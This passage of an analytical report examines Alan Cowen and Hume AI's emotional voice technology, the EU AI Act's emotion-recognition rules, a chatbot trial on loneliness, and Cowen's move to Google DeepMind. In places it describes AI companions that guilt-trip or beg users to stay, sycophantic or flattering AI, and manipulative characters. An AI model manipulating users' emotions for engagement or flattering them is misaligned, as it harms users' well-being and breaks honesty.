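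AI companions are harder to defend, because the relationship is the product. Laporte worried that children would befriend AI characters like Dot, which Hume AI voices for the games company Niantic, and mentioned that Character.AI had just announced a ban on under-18s. Cowen replied that people also empathise with characters in films. Noggle lends this comparison some support, listing drama that plays on the emotions among the cases where manipulation may not be wrong at all. But unlike a film, a companion adapts to one person, has no set ending and may beg them to stay. Laporte suggested that users would learn to keep their distance, as cinema audiences once had, and Cowen said he hoped so.

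Laporte also quoted researchers who consider loneliness useful because it drives people to seek company. An AI that relieved it might leave them more isolated. Cowen said Hume AI worries about this too, and that the way to avoid it is to train on long-term well-being. People who fall in love with a bot and withdraw from others end up worse off, so a model trained this way should learn to encourage human relationships.

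For that to work, developers must be able to detect the effect. OpenAI and MIT researchers looked for it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. They assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these.

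People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. The researchers didn't decide who would use it more, so this doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them. Lonely people may talk to it more. The study also had no condition without a chatbot, so we don't know whether going without one would have been better or worse.

The trial's findings on dependence are mildly reassuring for Hume AI, which sells expressive voices, though its findings on comfort are mildly disappointing. The trial raises more doubt about Cowen's training plan, because if a month with nearly a thousand people doesn't show whether an engaging voice affects loneliness differently from text, the effect of a single reply will be harder still to detect, even for a company with millions of users.

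Satisfaction with human company might be a better outcome to train on, since it was the measure that exposed the sycophantic AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

### The EU AI Act

Laporte said on the programme that the EU had banned emotion recognition. Cowen corrected him ("it's not officially banned") but harshly criticised the EU AI Act. As he described it, developers may let an AI respond to people's expressions but may not attach emotion labels to them. A company could therefore sell an AI that exploits users' emotions to keep them engaged, while anyone studying the manipulation would have to label the expressions, which would be illegal "or at least heavily restricted". He thought the law was well intended but could not possibly have a positive impact.

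The ban is much narrower than this suggests. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). It applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as face or voice recordings, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. Other emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions by voice, which is prohibited. It is hard to see why Cowen thinks no good can come of banning such monitoring, since workers can't easily refuse it and the Hume Initiative's own principles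 require informed consent.

He is partly right about labels. The AI Act's current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The definition doesn't mention labels, but a product that reports a score for contempt is more likely to meet it than a voice model that only whispers back to someone who whispers. The Act is therefore probably a bigger problem for Hume AI's measurement products than for EVI.

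Cowen's claim about research is mostly wrong. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university team could build software to label the emotions in recorded conversations and check whether a companion exploits lonely users. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt, so they didn't need such software. Cowen's complaint fits better when a company wants to monitor its customers' emotions in a live product, where the research exemptions are less likely to apply.

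The Act also directly bans manipulative, deceptive or exploitative uses of AI that "materially distort" people's behaviour and lead to significant harm, according to *The EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, a summary by the compliance company Modulos. That is a high threshold, and a companion that guilt-trips someone into staying for another half a minute would probably not reach it, even if it did so every night. Cowen has therefore found a real gap, but it comes from the harm threshold and has little to do with labels.

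Amendments that took effect in July 2026 kept the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. They also banned AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. Until then, a company that wants to check whether its companion app exploits customers' emotions faces fewer restrictions than Cowen feared.

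## What changed in his message after EVI launched?

Cowen barely mentioned AI companions in his first interviews, because in 2022 Hume AI sold software that measured people and had no product that talked to them. After EVI launched in March 2024, he spoke mostly about conversation and became more critical of engagement as a goal. He still demanded that AI serve people's well-being, and he had already described how to train language models on people's reactions before EVI existed.

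### From measuring people to talking to them

On thoughtbot in April 2022, Cowen described models that could distinguish 28 kinds of facial expression, 24 kinds of vocal burst and 16 kinds of prosody. A telehealth company could use them to direct patients to the right help, and researchers could use them to divide a disorder into finer diagnoses. He hoped for lots of small customers, but he also wanted to influence digital assistants, which he said were "mostly in the hands of a few companies".

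His list of uses was longer by December 2023. On The Cognitive Revolution he mentioned screening for Parkinson's disease, video diaries for patients in depression trials, and software that detects when a student has drifted off during a lecture and offers to repeat that part. Labenz asked about detecting drowsy drivers. He had gathered from Hume AI's materials that language alone was almost useless for this, but that adding the face and voice raised accuracy above 90 per cent. Cowen replied that a language model wouldn't help because people who are talking usually aren't drowsy. The signal is in the face, which changes even while the eyes are open. The company charged 2.76 cents a minute for audio and video, or about $1.66 an hour, and nothing extra for a model trained on the client's own examples.

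In most of these cases, the customer wanted to learn about someone else, such as a driver, a patient or an employee on the phone. EVI instead analyses the voice of the person it is talking to and uses the result in its reply. Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming*, a report on the launch, listed uses from customer service and healthcare to virtual and augmented reality. That month, Cowen pitched EVI to Every's readers as a general interface between people and software.

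The next version followed in September 2024. Cowen, in *Introducing EVI 2, our new foundational AI voice model*, emphasised that it answered in under a second, could rap on request, and could take on many personalities and accents. Underneath, it still relied on the company's recordings and surveys, according to VentureBeat's *Who needs GPT-4o Voice Mode?*

By January 2025 his main selling point was that every product could have its own voice. In Tech Brew's *This startup wants to make LLMs more emotive*, he gave the example of a hotel that wants an AI concierge. Hume AI would generate the voice, and the conversation would feel more like talking to a real concierge. Developers could already adjust qualities such as "nasality" and "assertiveness". Cowen argued that tone carries information, since a therapist acknowledges a patient's feelings partly through tone. He said a flat voice would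 be a bad experience. The reporter found EVI more expressive than most chatbots, and at times slightly exhausting.

In February 2025, Hume AI launched Octave, which generates speech in a voice the developer describes. It launched EVI 3 in June with the slogan "Understand and generate any voice". In October, Cowen explained on TWiT that companies used to record actors at length and clone their voices. Hume AI instead trained a model to invent a voice from a written description, much as a video generator can produce a person who doesn't exist. The model can also clone a real voice from less than 30 seconds of speech.

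Dot, the character Hume AI voices for Niantic, came out of this work. Niantic writes a single prompt that sets what Dot does, how it sounds and how it behaves. Dot appears through augmented-reality glasses and can act as a tour guide. As of October 2025, people had encountered it only in a demonstration, and Cowen left any release to Niantic. When Laporte brought up *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI, Cowen said Dot was more like the film's video-game character who keeps swearing at the hero.

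The older uses continued after EVI launched. Cowen told Tech Brew that customers were using the voice technology for customer service, telehealth, digital therapy, journaling and sales calls. But where a telehealth company might once have used Hume AI's scores to decide which clinician a patient should see, it could now have the AI talk to the patient.

### An older idea

Cowen had this kind of AI in mind from the start. He told Pytel in 2022 that a digital assistant that heard frustration in a user's voice could change its answer, and that its developers could also "backpropagate" the fact that the answer was unsatisfactory. Backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, works out how much each of the network's internal settings contributed to an error, so that training can adjust each one slightly. So he was already proposing to use people's reactions as a training signal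 as well as a measurement.

In December 2023, Cowen explained on The Cognitive Revolution how a measurement product could be used to build a conversational AI. He said a company could use a model trained on managers' judgments to score millions of customer-service calls that nobody had judged, then use the scores to train an AI to behave like a good agent. Hume AI was already testing a system that processed the user's speech and facial expressions and replied aloud. Study participants talked to the system and reported whether the experience was good. EVI came out about three months later.

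Cowen has sometimes simplified this history. On TWiT he said the Hume Initiative had written its guidelines for "essentially what we have today", meaning AI that speaks to people and understands their expressions. In 2022, though, he listed digital assistants as only one of the uses the guidelines covered.

### What he thinks of engagement

Cowen's remarks about engagement changed most clearly, from treating the harm of optimising for it as an exception to treating it as the normal result. In 2022 he told Pytel that the strategies companies used to optimise their algorithms had mostly been good proxies for people's well-being. He called engagement "not necessarily a bad proxy" for whether people want to spend time on something, but added that "it's not good in all cases". In 2025 he told the TWiT hosts, "Across most applications, optimizing for engagement is going to be an issue."

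The two remarks are about different technology, though. In 2022 Cowen was talking about existing algorithms, such as one that draws an irritable person into a comment thread. That kind of algorithm can only choose from other people's posts, while a conversational AI can say whatever will keep a particular listener talking. He also expected then that an algorithm's goals would matter more as AI became smarter and controlled more of people's surroundings. His harsher verdict in 2025 follows fairly naturally from that, so it is probably not a reversal.

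The change also began before EVI. In a January 2023 post about its investment in Hume AI, the venture-capital firm Union Square Ventures contrasted optimising for happiness and satisfaction with the "engagement-driven methods" behind many applications. These are the investor's words, but they suggest that people were already using this contrast to present the company. In April 2024, weeks after the launch, Cowen himself warned about AI characters that win inappropriate sympathy.

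Dot tests his new position because games companies have reason to want players to come back, and Cowen defended Dot partly as entertainment. He didn't tell the hosts whether anyone was optimising Dot for players' well-being, or how they would measure it.

### Who raised which risks?

The risks under discussion changed too. The table shows who brought up each one in three long interviews, two before the launch and one after.

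| Risk | thoughtbot, April 2022 | The Cognitive Revolution, December 2023 | TWiT, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias by sex, age or ethnicity | Cowen | Cowen | Nobody |
| Privacy or surveillance | Cowen | Cowen, in passing | Nobody |
| Optimising for engagement | Cowen | Nobody | Cowen |
| AI that flatters | Nobody | Labenz | Laporte |
| Long relationships with AI | Nobody | Labenz, in passing | Laporte |
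| AI that deepens isolation | Nobody | Nobody | Laporte |

Cowen talked a lot about privacy in 2022. He thought the public was "probably justifiably skeptical" about whether companies would use emotional data for or against them. But he didn't see a privacy problem when an algorithm runs on the user's phone, never sends the data anywhere and does something the user wants, such as choosing better music. He attributed some of people's unease to an old instinct to beware of predators watching from the bushes. That instinct may explain why cameras make people nervous, but it is irrelevant to whether employers should be allowed to score their staff.

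The hosts' questions account for much of the later change. Pytel's programme is about building companies, and he asked about customers, investors and how the guidelines worked. Laporte interviewed Cowen in the week that Character.AI announced its ban on under-18s and, as Laporte put it, Sam Altman of OpenAI admitted that millions of people took their troubles to ChatGPT, so he would have asked any guest from a voice-AI company about attachment. Labenz had raised a form of flattery in 2023, when he complained that GPT-4 was reluctant to tell him he looked bad in a photograph. He also asked what would happen once people had long relationships with AI, and Cowen answered with his general case for optimising well-being.

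Bias probably dropped out of Cowen's message because of the new product. The hosts' questions can't explain the change, because he had brought bias up himself in both earlier interviews. Bias was central to selling measurement, since a client who buys a score needs to know that it doesn't depend on the speaker's age. It also matters to a conversational AI, because a model that mistakes an accent for irritation will give the wrong reply, and the user may never find out why. Neither Cowen nor the hosts discussed on TWiT another risk the product brought, which is that anyone who can clone a voice from half a minute of speech can impersonate its owner.

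Cowen favoured AI characters for children throughout, but he became more careful about how he defended them. In 2022 he told Pytel about Moxie, a robot meant to help children's emotional development, and called it "a great toy". Three years later, when Laporte asked what could go wrong with Dot, Cowen was the first to mention children. He thought Dot showed that AI could interact with them safely, within guardrails, and that they couldn't confuse it with a human with needs of their own.

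Public events probably sharpened these conversations but did not start Cowen's concern. He warned about manipulative characters a year before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, and he had discussed companionship for isolated people on *Double Tap* by August 2024. Only two of the four full transcripts come from after the launch, and one of those is mostly about voice models and emotion theory. A claim that he changed his mind about attachment or flattery would rest almost entirely on *Intelligent Machines*, where Laporte chose those subjects. The evidence on engagement is better because Cowen raised that subject himself both times.

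Some of Cowen's message hardly changed. He presented the well-being objective and the binding guidelines in much the same terms in 2022 and 2025. He also claimed that ethics is good for business both before the launch, to Pytel in 2022, and after it, to Shipper in 2024, though he didn't repeat the claim to the *Intelligent Machines* hosts.

### The move to Google DeepMind

Hume AI (2026) announced in a press release on 22 January that Cowen had joined Google, that Google would license some of Hume AI's technology, and that Andrew Ettinger was the new chief executive. Ettinger came from Appen, which supplies AI companies with training data. The licence is non-exclusive, so Hume AI can sell the technology to others. The Decoder called the deal "a covert takeover with extra steps" and, citing Wired, reported that about seven engineers went with Cowen to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,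 to improve the voice of its Gemini models.

Cowen had wanted to influence the few companies that control digital assistants, and he now works for one of them. He appears to have said very little in public since. In the press release he praised his successor, Ettinger, and called Hume AI's data, evaluation and reinforcement learning "exactly what frontier labs and enterprises need". He didn't mention well-being, but a few lines of praise are weak evidence of what he now thinks.

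Hume AI, the company Cowen left, has changed its message more than he has. When he appeared on NVIDIA's podcast in 2022, the company said it aimed to ensure that AI is "built to serve human goals and emotional well-being". In November 2026, it described itself as building "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI". The page with that description mentions well-being only under David Hume, in a history of emotion science. The company's customers have changed too. Ettinger expected research partnerships with AI laboratories and other companies to bring in more than $100 million of revenue in 2026. These partners buy voice data, evaluations and a "voice gym" for training their own models.

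Hume AI now measures AI voices with a benchmark it developed from more than a million human ratings, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*. The current version includes 785,000 ratings of systems that read text aloud and 48,000 of systems that take in speech and answer in speech, so only about 6 per cent of these ratings concern the kind of AI that Cowen spent 2024 promoting. Hume AI's *Voice is becoming AI's primary interface. Our evaluation methods haven't caught up* lists understanding, expression, appropriateness and reliability as the qualities to measure. A voice could do well on all four and still leave a lonely user worse off after a year. Hume AI also sells the results as preference data for training, which looks a lot like the human feedback that Cowen said in 2023 would never scale.

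Keverenge and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch*, reported in November that Google was developing a feature that would let users describe the accent, tone and speed they want for Gemini's voice. Hume AI was selling much the same thing in 2025, but the resemblance doesn't show that Cowen's team built Google's feature. Hume AI's terms of use bind ordinary customers to the Hume Initiative's guidelines, but the company didn't say in its January announcement whether the licence binds Google to them too.
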